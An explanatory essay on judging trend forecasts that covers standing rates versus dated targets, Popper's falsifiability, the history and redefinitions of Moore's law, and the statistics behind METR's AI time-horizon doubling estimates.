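# Standing rates and dated targets in technology forecasting: how to assess a claim that a trend will continue

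## What a standing rate and a dated target each assert

Technology forecasters estimate how the performance, cost or use of a technology will change. They often use trend extrapolation, which means measuring how fast a quantity has grown or fallen and assuming that the rate will continue. They have extrapolated the number of components on a computer chip, the price of solar panels and, more recently, the difficulty of the tasks that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can complete.

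A standing rate is a forecast that gives a speed and no end date, as in "it doubles every year". A dated target gives a value and a date, as in "it will reach 1,600 by the end of year 4". The two are easy to confuse because a forecaster who knows the quantity's current value can calculate one from the other. But a quantity can satisfy either claim without satisfying the other.

### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

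A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, as savings do at a fixed rate of compound interest. The time it takes to double is its doubling time. If Q₀ is the level at the start and D is the doubling time, the level after a time t is

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/D).

A quantity that grows at a yearly rate g has a doubling time of D = ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. The doubling time is one year at 100% growth, about 1.7 years at 50%, and a little over seven years at 10%. For a quantity that falls, such as a price, the equivalent measure is the halving time.

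On an ordinary chart exponential growth curves upward ever more steeply, and the early years flatten into the baseline. A logarithmic scale gives equal ratios equal distances, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 800 to 1,600. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line:

log₂ Q(t) = log₂ Q₀ + t/D.

The slope of the line, 1/D, is the number of doublings per year, and its height at the start is the starting level. A standing rate specifies the slope but not the starting level. A dated target specifies a single point, a level on a given date, which the series can reach by any path.

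### What each claim has to state

Both claims need a quantity that two people would measure in the same way. "AI ability" is too vague, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, devised a measure to replace it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. To find it, researchers time people on a set of tasks, fit a curve to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects the misreading that the time horizon is how long a model can work on its own.

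A well-defined quantity may still not be the one people care about. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that extending a steady line by another year or two often works reasonably well, but argues that nobody knows which height of the line corresponds to which real-world outcome. Its example is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A forecaster can easily project perplexity and still have no idea how well a model at that level will play chess. This limits standing rates and dated targets equally, since both are claims only about the measured quantity.

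A claim about a standing rate must also specify the rate and the period over which to measure it. "One doubling a year" could mean that the quantity doubles every year, or that it averages one doubling a year over any five years. Uneven growth can satisfy the second reading but not the first. The claim doesn't need a starting level, because it concerns the ratio between one year and the next, which is the same whether the quantity starts at 100 or at 80.

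A dated target consists of a value and a deadline. It doesn't have to include a starting level, but readers need one to judge how ambitious the target is. A target of 1,600 by year 4 is ambitious if the quantity is now 100, but not if it is already 1,500. A dated target is met if the quantity reaches the value by the deadline, even if it then keeps rising. If a series passes 1,600 in year 2 and stands at 5,000 in year 4, it has met the target, but a forecast that it would stand at exactly 1,600 in year 4 would be badly wrong.

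Both claims also need a tolerance, which is how far the measurements may stray before the claim counts as wrong. With a tolerance of 10%, a final value of 1,440 would still meet a target of 1,600, but with no tolerance even 1,599 would miss it. Forecasters often don't state a tolerance, which leaves people to argue about whether the forecast succeeded once they know the result.

Readers often mistake two other kinds of statement for a standing rate or a dated target. The first is a description of the past, such as "has doubled yearly since 2019", which makes no claim about next year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* states in its abstract that the time horizon of the best models "has been doubling approximately every seven months since 2019". That would still be true if all progress had stopped the day after publication, although the tense can lead readers to take it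 as a forecast. The second is a rate with a limit, such as "it will double every year for at least ten years". This is a forecast, but it leaves open what happens from year 11 on.

A dated target, as the term is used here, is a forecast, although in ordinary speech a target is something people aim at. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online forecasting textbook, defines a forecast as a prediction that is as accurate as the available information allows, a goal as what someone would like to happen, and a plan as the actions meant to bring the forecast into line with the goal. If a company's board announces 1,600 by year 4 to spur its engineers, that is a goal, and the board may reasonably have chosen a number it expects to miss. A shortfall would then count against the plan or the effort, not against anyone's judgement about the future. The same sentence can be both a goal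 and a forecast, and working towards the goal may help make the forecast come true.

### One series, four outcomes

An invented example shows how much the two claims can differ. A forecaster measures a quantity at 100 and claims both that it doubles every year and that it will reach 1,600 by year 4. The claims agree at the outset, since four doublings take 100 to 1,600. The table gives the quantity's true values from year 0 to year 4 in four possible futures.

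| | The series reaches 1,600 by year 4 | The series falls short of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| **It doubles every year** | 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 | 80, 160, 320, 640, 1,280 |
| **It does not double every year** | 100, 800, 1,600, 1,600, 1,600 | 100, 150, 225, 338, 506 |

In the top right-hand cell, the first measurement was wrong and the quantity actually started at 80. It then grew at exactly the forecast rate but still ended a fifth below the target. On a logarithmic chart, the true line runs parallel to the expected one and slightly below it, reaching 1,600 about four months late. The delay would also be four months for a target twenty years away.

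The series in the bottom-left cell grows eightfold in the first year, doubles in the second and then stops growing, so it meets the target two years early. Someone who looks only at the target will call the forecast a success, but the standing rate implies 3,200 for year 5, while the last two years of data suggest the series will stay at 1,600. Growth over the four years also averages exactly one doubling a year, so anyone who compares only the first and last values will report that the rate held. Whether it did depends on the period the claim specified.

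Both claims fail if growth is 50% a year (bottom right-hand cell). The series ends at 506, less than a third of the target, and would need almost three more years to reach 1,600. Unlike the delay caused by a wrong starting level, this one grows as the target is set further ahead. A target of 25,600 by year 8 would be reached nearly six years late.

### What evidence can settle, and when

A standing rate of one doubling a year is a claim about every future year. Apart from measurement error, a single year without a doubling refutes it, and that could be next year. No number of successful years can prove it, because there is always another year to come.

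The philosopher Karl Popper (1959) worked out the general form of this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. A single white raven refutes the universal statement "all ravens are black", but nobody can search all of space and time to verify it. A single white raven also verifies the existential statement "there are white ravens", which no search can show to be false. Popper called both kinds of statement "unilaterally decidable", meaning that experience can settle each of them in only one direction.

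"The quantity will reach 1,600 some day" is an existential statement with no time limit. It may come true, but no observation can count against it, since its defender can always ask for more time. Popper classed isolated statements of this kind as non-empirical, but allowed that a surrounding theory can give them content. His example was hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. Chemists who knew only that such an element should exist searched for it in vain until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his atomic theory. A "some day" forecast could gain content in the same way if it came with an account of what has to happen first.

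A deadline is a simpler way to make the claim refutable. In a later note Popper explained that a "there is" statement can still be refutable, but not when the awaited event "may be delayed beyond all bounds". A deadline limits the delay, so observation can refute the claim. A dated target can therefore be either confirmed or refuted, though at different times. It is confirmed on the day the series first reaches 1,600, which may be years early, but it can't be refuted before the deadline. If the series is at 200 at the end of year 3, it needs an eightfold rise in the last year, and the claim is not yet refuted even though most observers would give up on it.

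The intermediate forms are easier to judge. Anyone with the data can already check a description of the past. A rate claimed for ten years can fail in any of those years, and it is true if it holds for all ten. Popper classed statements about a finite period as singular statements, whatever their grammar, and they do not raise the problem of endless future cases.

The forecaster in the example derived 1,600 from a rate and a starting level, and missing that target does not by itself show which was wrong. Popper pointed out that when a prediction follows from a theory together with initial conditions, its failure shows only that at least one of them is wrong. One has to check each part separately. In the series that began at 80, every yearly ratio is exactly two, so the rate was right.

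This lets a defender of the rate cheat, because they can always blame a miss on the starting level or the instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts a similar objection that the philosopher Imre Lakatos made to Popper. Astronomers found Neptune where Newton's theory implied it should be, and people took this as a triumphant test of the theory. Lakatos argued that if astronomers had not found the planet, they would have blamed the atmosphere or an asteroid belt and kept the theory. Popper's remedy was to specify in advance which observations would count as a refutation. For a trend, that means publishing the measuring period and the tolerance along with the rate.

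When growth varies from year to year, a run of slow growth can make a standing rate steadily harder to believe without ever contradicting it outright. Suppose that a quantity doubles every year on average, but that the number of doublings in a single year follows a bell curve centered on one, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and that each year is independent of the others. A year with no growth or a decline would then occur about once in 44 years. Now suppose an observer sees steady growth of 50% a year, which is about 0.58 doublings. If the true average were one doubling, the chance of an average that low or lower would be about 20% over one year, 5% over four years and 1% over eight.

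Popper described the same difficulty with coins. If a supposedly fair coin keeps coming up heads, people will in practice stop believing it is fair, even though no finite run of heads is logically incompatible with fairness. He concluded that refuting a claim about probabilities requires a decision to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out. How closely the results must agree with the claim is a matter of degree, which he left to statisticians. In physics he could defend the decision because a real effect can be reproduced on demand, unlike a freak result. Forecasters cannot rerun the history of the chip industry, so they can only wait for a longer record or look for evidence outside the series.

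### Why a trend is not a law

Popper thought it a serious mistake to treat a trend as a law of nature, as people readily do with a standing rate that has no end date. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes at length, he attacked thinkers who believed that they had found laws of historical development. In his account, a law holds wherever its conditions hold, and scientists can test it on new instances, whereas a trend is a fact about a historical process that happens only once. A trend may well be explained by laws combined with particular circumstances, but it lasts only as long as those circumstances do. His example was Marx's trend towards the accumulation of means of production, which one would hardly expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population.

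A standing rate, then, covers an open-ended future, as a universal statement does, but no law supports it. Popper contrasted prophecies with scientific predictions, which usually take the form "if X happens, Y will follow". Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse without an "if" only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, so the conditions don't change. Industries and research fields are neither isolated nor repetitive. Extrapolations from a trend therefore always carry the proviso "other things remaining as they are", as Jordan (1963) argued in a discussion of Popper's views in *Philosophy and Ideology*. Jordan added that forecasters rarely know all the conditions a trend depends on, and that without this knowledge they cannot say how long it will continue.

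Popper's second argument bears directly on technology. The course of history depends on the growth of knowledge, and no society can scientifically predict what it will only know later, because it would then know it already. This seems right about the content of discoveries but is less convincing about rates. A forecaster may have good grounds for expecting the cost of a component to halve without knowing which invention will halve it, much as an insurer can estimate the number of fires in a city next year without knowing which houses will burn. Popper did not deny that trends exist or that watching them is useful, and short extrapolations often succeed. But his argument does rule out treating the past record as sufficient by itself, however long and smooth. He advised continually trying to imagine the conditions under which the trend would disappear.

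### What "indefinitely" can mean

Forecasters who give a rate but no end date sometimes say that the trend will continue "indefinitely". The word has at least three meanings, and what could disprove the forecast depends on which one the forecaster means.

Taken literally, a standing rate means that the trend will continue forever. Data from any year could refute this universal claim, but no amount of data could confirm it. The claim is also plainly false for most physical quantities. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, a millionfold in twenty and a trillionfold in forty, and eventually the material or the money runs out. Few forecasters mean that a trend will last forever, although critics sometimes respond as if they did.

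More often the word means that no end to the trend is now in sight. This describes the evidence available today, so a later break in the trend can't refute it, because there may have been no sign of the break at the time. A critic would have to show that people knew, or could have known, of signs of a limit when the forecaster spoke. Someone who wants a forecast has to ask the speaker for one, for instance a rate with a limit.

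The remaining meaning is "until a named condition changes", as in "it will double every year for as long as spending on research keeps growing by half each year". Popper's account of trends points towards this reading, and observers can test it. If spending keeps growing at that pace and the doubling stops, the claim is false. If spending slows first, the claim lapses and later data don't count for or against it. As with the literal reading, no number of years of doubling can finally confirm the claim while the condition still holds. This reading works only if the forecaster names the condition in advance and other people can observe it independently of the trend. If a forecaster says that doubling will continue "while the fundamentals remain sound", and learns that the fundamentals have weakened only when the doubling stops, no data could contradict the claim.

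## Moore's law as a dated forecast and as a standing rate

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals, now usually given as two years. The original version had a time limit and a dated target, though most people now quote it as a standing rate. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, set it out in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965). He wrote the article for the magazine *Electronics*, which had asked him to forecast the industry's next ten years.

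### Three claims from 1965

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many components (transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors) on one piece of silicon. Adding components at first makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and packaging. But it also makes a ruinous defect more likely, so beyond a certain point the cost per component rises again. Moore's quantity was the number of components at which each one costs least, which he put at about 50 in 1965. *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) explains that he took this number as a guide to the most complex chips on sale because costs rise so steeply past the minimum that nobody would go far beyond it.

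In a single paragraph, Moore wrote that this number had roughly doubled each year, that he saw no reason why the rate should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years, and that the number would therefore be 65,000 by 1975. The first claim describes the past, the second gives a rate with a limit rather than an open-ended standing rate, and the third is a dated target.

Moore's graph uses a logarithmic scale on which each step is a doubling. The line starts at one component (a single transistor) in 1959, reaches 2⁶ = 64 in 1965, and reaches 2¹⁶ = 65,536 in 1975, after ten more doublings.

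The past rate rested on only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that the last point was a device with about sixty components that Fairchild had in its laboratory but had not yet introduced. Going from one component to sixty in six years takes 5.9 doublings, so the claim was accurate for what Fairchild could build but less accurate for what customers could buy. In a 2005 Intel interview that accompanies a reprint of the *Electronics* article, Moore said the most complex chips then on the market had about 30 components. With 30 as the last point, the doubling time would have been about 15 months, and the same extrapolation would have given fewer than 9,000 components in 1975.

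The most complex chip of 1975 was a memory with 32,000 components, half of the 65,000 that Moore had forecast. By his own count, complexity had doubled nine times in ten years instead of ten. That one missing doubling left the rate 10% below the forecast (0.9 doublings a year, or one every 13 months) and the component count 50% below it. Read strictly, the dated target failed, but Moore had not expected much precision and thought this a good fit for a thousandfold increase. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) likewise accepts the factor of two, but notes that the chip had only 16,000 transistors. Counting transistors alone, it reached a quarter of the target.

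Moore also gave a figure of about 1,000 components for 1970, although his line passes through 2,048 that year. Doubling annually from 1,000 gives 32,000 in 1975, which matches the actual count. The match is probably luck, but it shows how much a target depends on the starting level.

The claim about the next ten years was the most accurate. Growth stayed close to one doubling a year until 1975 and then slowed immediately, so "at least 10 years" was roughly true, with no margin. If annual doubling had continued as a standing rate, chips would have had 70 trillion components by 2005. In his interview that year, Moore mentioned a chip with 1.7 billion transistors.

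### Why Moore changed the rate in 1975

Ten years after the article Moore, by then at Intel, looked into what had caused the growth. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, started from the 65,000-fold increase that annual doubling implies for the years 1959 to 1975 and split it into three factors:

20 (larger chips) × 32 (finer lines) × about 100 (cleverness) ≈ 65,000.

Moore used "cleverness" to mean designs that wasted less space, for instance by shrinking the gaps that isolate components. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer, since he saw no fundamental obstacle to either in the near future. But he thought cleverness was nearly exhausted and that better packing could add at most another factor of four. The 32,000-component chip was already a charge-coupled device (CCD), a kind of memory that passes packets of charge between tightly packed electrodes.

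The two factors other than cleverness multiply to 640 over 16 years. That is 9.3 doublings, or one about every 21 months. Moore rounded the numbers and attributed half of the progress to cleverness. Without that half, the rate falls from one doubling a year to one every two years.

Moore wrote that doubling every two years would replace annual doubling by the end of the decade, and that chips with several million components could be expected within ten years, which was a second dated target. He did not expect the rate to change at once because he knew that Intel had a CCD memory with four times the capacity nearly ready and was working on one with sixteen times the capacity. He thought these would keep annual doubling going for a while. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from packaging materials were erasing bits at random. CCDs were especially sensitive to them, and Intel never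 brought the new memories to market. Moore recounted in 1995 that the rate changed straight away.

His forecast of the new rate was therefore about right, but chips had fewer components than he had forecast. Starting from 32,000 components, five years of annual doubling followed by five years at the slower rate gives almost 6 million in 1985, while ten years at the slower rate gives only about 1 million. After 1980 the two lines run parallel, so every later level arrives five years late, much like the invented series that started at 80 instead of 100. The actual shortfall was somewhat smaller, because the doubling time was closer to the 21 months implied by Moore's factors than to his rounded two years. Moore later wrote that starting the new slope in 1975 would have made the prediction much more accurate.

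This forecast is more impressive than the one from 1965 because Moore predicted a trend break, a lasting change in the rate, by studying its causes. Extending the curve could not have revealed it. The timing helped him somewhat. According to Semiconductor Digest, the slowdown had already begun by 1975, and a 64-kilobit memory chip due in 1976 on the old trend did not go on sale until 1979.

Moore was less accurate in the same speech when he simply extended a past trend. He expected silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips, to keep growing about as fast as the chips. A colleague later pointed out that this implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. In 2006 the industry was using 300-millimetre (about 12-inch) wafers.

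### How the law stayed true

Moore's law has a reputation for decades of accuracy, but over those decades people changed both the rate and the quantity.

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Components on the most complex chip | 1959–1965 | 12 months |
| Components on the most complex chip | 1965–1975 | 13 months |
| Components or transistors on the largest chip | 1975–2005 | 23 months |
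| Transistors per square millimetre of memory chip | late 1970s to mid-1990s | 26 months |
| Computer performance | the popular version | 18 months |

The 23 months come from comparing the 32,000 components of 1975 with the 1.7 billion transistors of 2005.

In the late 1970s the usual measure became dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of computers. A DRAM chip consists of identical repeating cells, so it is easy to design at the highest density a factory can manage and to compare with its predecessors. An exponential curve fitted to 43 DRAM chips from five generations shows density doubling about every 26 months and explains 76% of the variation. The trend is fairly steady, but people only later named it "Moore's law". Moore had written only that the new slope "might approximate" a doubling every two years, and a measured doubling time of 20 or 30 months would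 have fitted that description about as well.

Density also leaves out the growth in chip area. If chips had kept growing by 20% a year, which is Semiconductor Digest's figure for the years before 1975, the number of transistors per chip would have doubled about every 17 months. One person could then quote 26 months for density and another 17 months for transistors per chip, and both would be right about the same chips. With microprocessors, which are less dense than memory, people also began to measure total transistors per chip and instructions per second.

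The "18 months" version is about performance. In the 2005 interview, Moore attributed it to Dave House, an Intel colleague who reasoned that if complexity doubled every two years and transistors also got faster, performance would double every 18 months. Moore insisted that he had never said 18 months himself, though he had come close. In an earlier interview, Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, he said that "for a while" the industry had been doubling every 18 months, referring to transistors.

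Semiconductor Digest's 2003 article also gives a doubling time of about 18 months for transistor counts, apparently through a misreading of Moore. He had said that larger chips and finer lines accounted for about 60% of the progress, which the article treats as growth of 60% a year. But total progress was one doubling a year, and 60% of that rate is a doubling every 20 months. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019), looking back over 40 years, concluded that the industry had kept to a doubling about every 24 months.

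The choice of data points also made the record look smoother. Moore's 1975 graph contains no chips from 1965 to 1968, when designers lagged behind what factories could make. He explained in 1979 that he had difficulty finding products from those years that came close to the potential limit. Leaving those years out is reasonable if the aim is to show what factories could make, but a graph limited to chips near the expected line cannot show a shortfall. A frontier series, which keeps the best result achieved up to each date, would have shown slower growth in those years instead of a gap. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in two widely read articles without explaining how Moore had chosen the points, so it looked like a record of uninterrupted growth.

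Moore's law became famous because it did well, so judging trend extrapolation by it alone also introduces selection bias. At a 1964 conference in New York, one executive predicted that the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year in about ten years. Another expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and a third expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Moore noted that, together, these forecasts implied the whole industry's yearly output would cost $30,000 to make. He had thought the forecast of 750 million gates the most perceptive, but it proved far too low. The forecast of 250,000 gates on a wafer, which he had thought ridiculous, came true.

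### From forecast to goal

Companies began to plan around the trend. In 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, drew up a roadmap of the technology the industry would need, and in 1999 the roadmap became international. Moore described the roadmap as formalising the goal of a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years. By 2002 Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, was calling the law "a fundamental expectation" within the company (Laws 2015, *Moore's Law@50*).

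A company that expected its rivals to keep pace with Moore's law had to keep pace too. The price of finished silicon per unit of area had stayed roughly constant for decades, so a company that fitted fewer transistors into the same area had a higher cost per transistor, and its products were slower.

This weakens the record as evidence for a standing rate. When companies spend what it takes to reach a goal, their success shows that the goal was possible and affordable, but not that the rate would have been the same without the goal or will continue once the cost becomes too high. The law is then closer to a conditional claim that the doubling will continue for as long as companies can and will pay for it. If so, spending may be an earlier sign of a slowdown than transistor counts. Moore was already worried about spending in 1995, when transistor counts were still on course. A typical production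 machine had cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, and he increasingly thought that money would determine the pace of progress.

The self-fulfilling prophecy can explain at most part of the regularity. The roadmap dates from 1994, about two decades after the two-year pace began, and Moore doubted that anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. Competition between companies accounts for some of the regularity. American companies tried new techniques on their 64-kilobit memories and ran late, while Japanese companies improved an existing design and reached the market almost two years before them. Earlier, when only a few companies made each type of chip, such a delay could have held back the whole generation.

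Awareness of the trend at one point sped it up. Once companies recognised that a new generation was arriving every three years, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of one another.

A shared goal could not keep the schedule going forever either. The computer scientist John Hennessy noted in a slide presentation that the international roadmap had ended ten years earlier because it had become too hard, and that the time between generations was increasing (Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*).

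### Transistor density and cost in 2026

Growth in the number of transistors per chip has slowed. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, plotted transistor counts for central processors from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years, and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". *Silicon-based Josephson junction field-effect transistors enabling cryogenic logic and quantum technologies* (2025) reports that transistor density doubled every two years until 2017, although the last two generations of that period took longer to develop. Progress in memory, which was once used to measure Moore's law, has slowed more. *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that manufacturers can no longer shrink the cells of SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, and that DRAM has cost about the same per byte for more than a decade.

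The cost per transistor, which used to fall, is now rising. It fell by 20–30% a year because each generation doubled the density, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make with N5, a process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and will cost about $11 with A16, three generations later. The A16 figure is the middle of a wide range, from the high single digits to the low teens, and Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than he is of the exact figure.

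Reported wafer prices support the same conclusion. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives $18,000 to $20,000 for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, about $30,000 for the 2-nanometre one and possibly $45,000 for A16. On these figures, each step raises the price by at least 50%. Buyers therefore pay more per transistor unless the newer process fits at least 50% more transistors on a wafer, and density gains have become smaller.

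Moore proposed a test for this in the 1990s. According to the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson, he believed the law would fail if the cost per unit of area rose by more than 30% (Hutcheson, in *Moore's Law broken?*). Wafer prices include the manufacturer's profit, so they don't measure cost directly, but increases of 50% are well above 30%.

Moore's 1965 definition included cost, because it tracked the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. According to Bajarin's figures, the newest process no longer makes the cheapest transistors, so Moore's law in its original sense no longer holds for large AI chips, even though manufacturers can still fit more transistors on them.

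People are redefining the law again. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, declares the version about falling costs dead and proposes one about the value that chips deliver. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reported that the Belgian research centre imec had redefined the law in a roadmap to 2038, published in June 2026, with more emphasis on the size of a chip's basic cells. A rising cost per transistor would not contradict either version.

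## Estimating a rate and turning it into a date

Moore based his 1965 rate on five data points. METR bases its estimates of how fast AI ability grows on only a few more. Its January 2026 revision covers 14 models, 11 of which set a record when they came out. Much as Moore did, METR fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But METR has to estimate each model's time horizon statistically, whereas the components on a chip can be counted. Errors in these estimates usually distort the level of the trend more than its slope.

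### From test results to a time horizon

METR's tasks take humans anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher, gave examples in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, recorded in September 2025. One of the easiest is to pick, from a few file names, the file most likely to contain a password. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, can do it. An intermediate task, writing 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small data file, takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the hardest, repairing a neural network with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside it), takes machine-learning engineers about eight hours to do reasonably well.

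To set a task's length, METR pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. If nobody tried or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the time. The length matters because it strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR then fits a curve to the model's results:

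p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. This chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the time horizon. The other parameter, β, describes how steeply this chance falls as tasks get longer.

The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, has a time horizon of a little over two hours. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeds every time on about a third and fails every time on another third.

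### From time horizons to a doubling time

A second fit turns the horizons into a rate. For each model, let xᵢ be the release date and yᵢ = log₂ hᵢ. The least-squares line is the one for which the squared vertical distances to the points add up to the smallest total. Its slope is

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. If the dates are in days, b is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time is D = 1/b.

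METR's March 2025 figure of seven months came from fitting such a line to models released since 2019. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic growth, and the exponential fitted much better. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's later data about equally well, and their forecasts differ widely.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the revision of January 2026, gives three doubling times.

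| Models included | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Released since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| Released since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

### How the estimation window moves the rate

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. All three figures come from the same series. They differ because recent growth is faster than early growth, and a long estimation window averages the two. A doubling time quoted without its window can therefore mislead readers by a wide margin. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original figure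 was seven months, and four is roughly the figure for models since 2023.

A short window picks up a change of pace sooner, but the estimate becomes much less precise. Suppose that r record-setting models come out each year at even intervals, and that the window is W years long. The denominator in the slope formula is then about rW³/12. If the points scatter independently around the line with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the slope is

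σ × √(12 / (rW³)).

Halving the window multiplies the error in the estimated rate by about 2.8, because the window holds half as many points and they cover half as much time. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days for models released since 2023. METR gives no interval for models released since 2024.

Forecasters can also look at the data first and then choose the window that suits their argument. METR avoided this by publishing results for several windows. Determining whether the steeper recent slope is a real trend break requires a separate test. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI ability but not on a fourth.

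### How the task set moves the rate

The January revision enlarged METR's test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165.3 days to 130.8, even though the models had not changed. A doubling time that is 21% shorter means 26% more doublings a year; METR describes the change as 20% faster progress.

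The line became steeper because the new tasks lowered its early points and raised its late ones. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. Between the first GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old task suite and 6.5 times on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, "time horizon" now refers to a different quantity than before, just as the meaning of "Moore's law" changed several times.

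The estimated doubling time for the whole period since 2019 barely changed with the new tasks, from 195.8 days to 196.5. This agreement is weaker evidence for the estimate than it seems, because METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them on the new tasks. Those models' release dates are far from the average, so they strongly affect the estimated slope.

Extending the trend backwards shows how much the new tasks changed the estimate of growth since 2023. Rein did this informally in the podcast, starting from two-hour tasks in September 2025 and arriving at 15-minute tasks around the time of GPT-4. METR's figures allow a stricter check. Projecting back from GPT-5 on the old suite at the long-run rate gives a horizon of about 14 minutes in November 2023. METR measured 8.5 minutes for that month's version of GPT-4, with an interval from 4 to 16, so the rate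 fits tolerably. On the new suite, the same calculation gives 22 minutes, but METR measured 3.6, with an interval ending at 7.5, so a seven-month doubling time no longer fits growth since 2023.

Some doublings may also be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, so models crossed this easier range when METR measured the fastest growth. Part of that growth may reflect the tasks rather than a faster rise in ability. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the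 time horizons themselves grew exponentially.

A different set of tasks gives a similar doubling time but a very different time horizon for the same model. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval from 3.8 to 5.8. METR's estimate of 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, lies inside that interval. But Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 38 hours on WeirdML and about 12 hours on METR's tasks.

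### How a frontier series moves the rate

METR fits its trend line only to frontier models, those that beat the best earlier result, which make up 17 of the 33 models in its old data. This makes sense if the question is what the best available AI can do. If METR included every model, the slope would depend partly on how many small, cheap ones it happened to test.

The drawback is that a frontier series keeps lucky measurements. A model that scores too high by chance enters the series as a record, and a slightly better model that scores accurately may never enter. Suppose three models are equally able and the measurement error has a standard deviation of half a doubling. The highest of the three scores will on average be about 0.4 doublings too high. A constant bias raises the whole line without changing its slope, but if METR tests more models each year, the bias grows and the trend looks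 faster than it is.

METR also does not test every important release, and it warns readers not to treat its online chart as a complete record of the most capable models. If METR skips a record-setting model, the frontier appears flat for a few months and then jumps. One such gap can visibly change the slope in a short window.

### Measuring near the top of the scale

The latest models are also the hardest to measure, because they fail few tasks in the suite. METR (2026) examined this problem in a March note on its modelling choices. It mostly used Opus 4.6, whose time horizon it estimated at 11 hours 59 minutes. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so little data constrained the upper end of the fitted curve.

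When the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The fitted curve had sloped gently to account for occasional failures on easy tasks. Without those failures it could be steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

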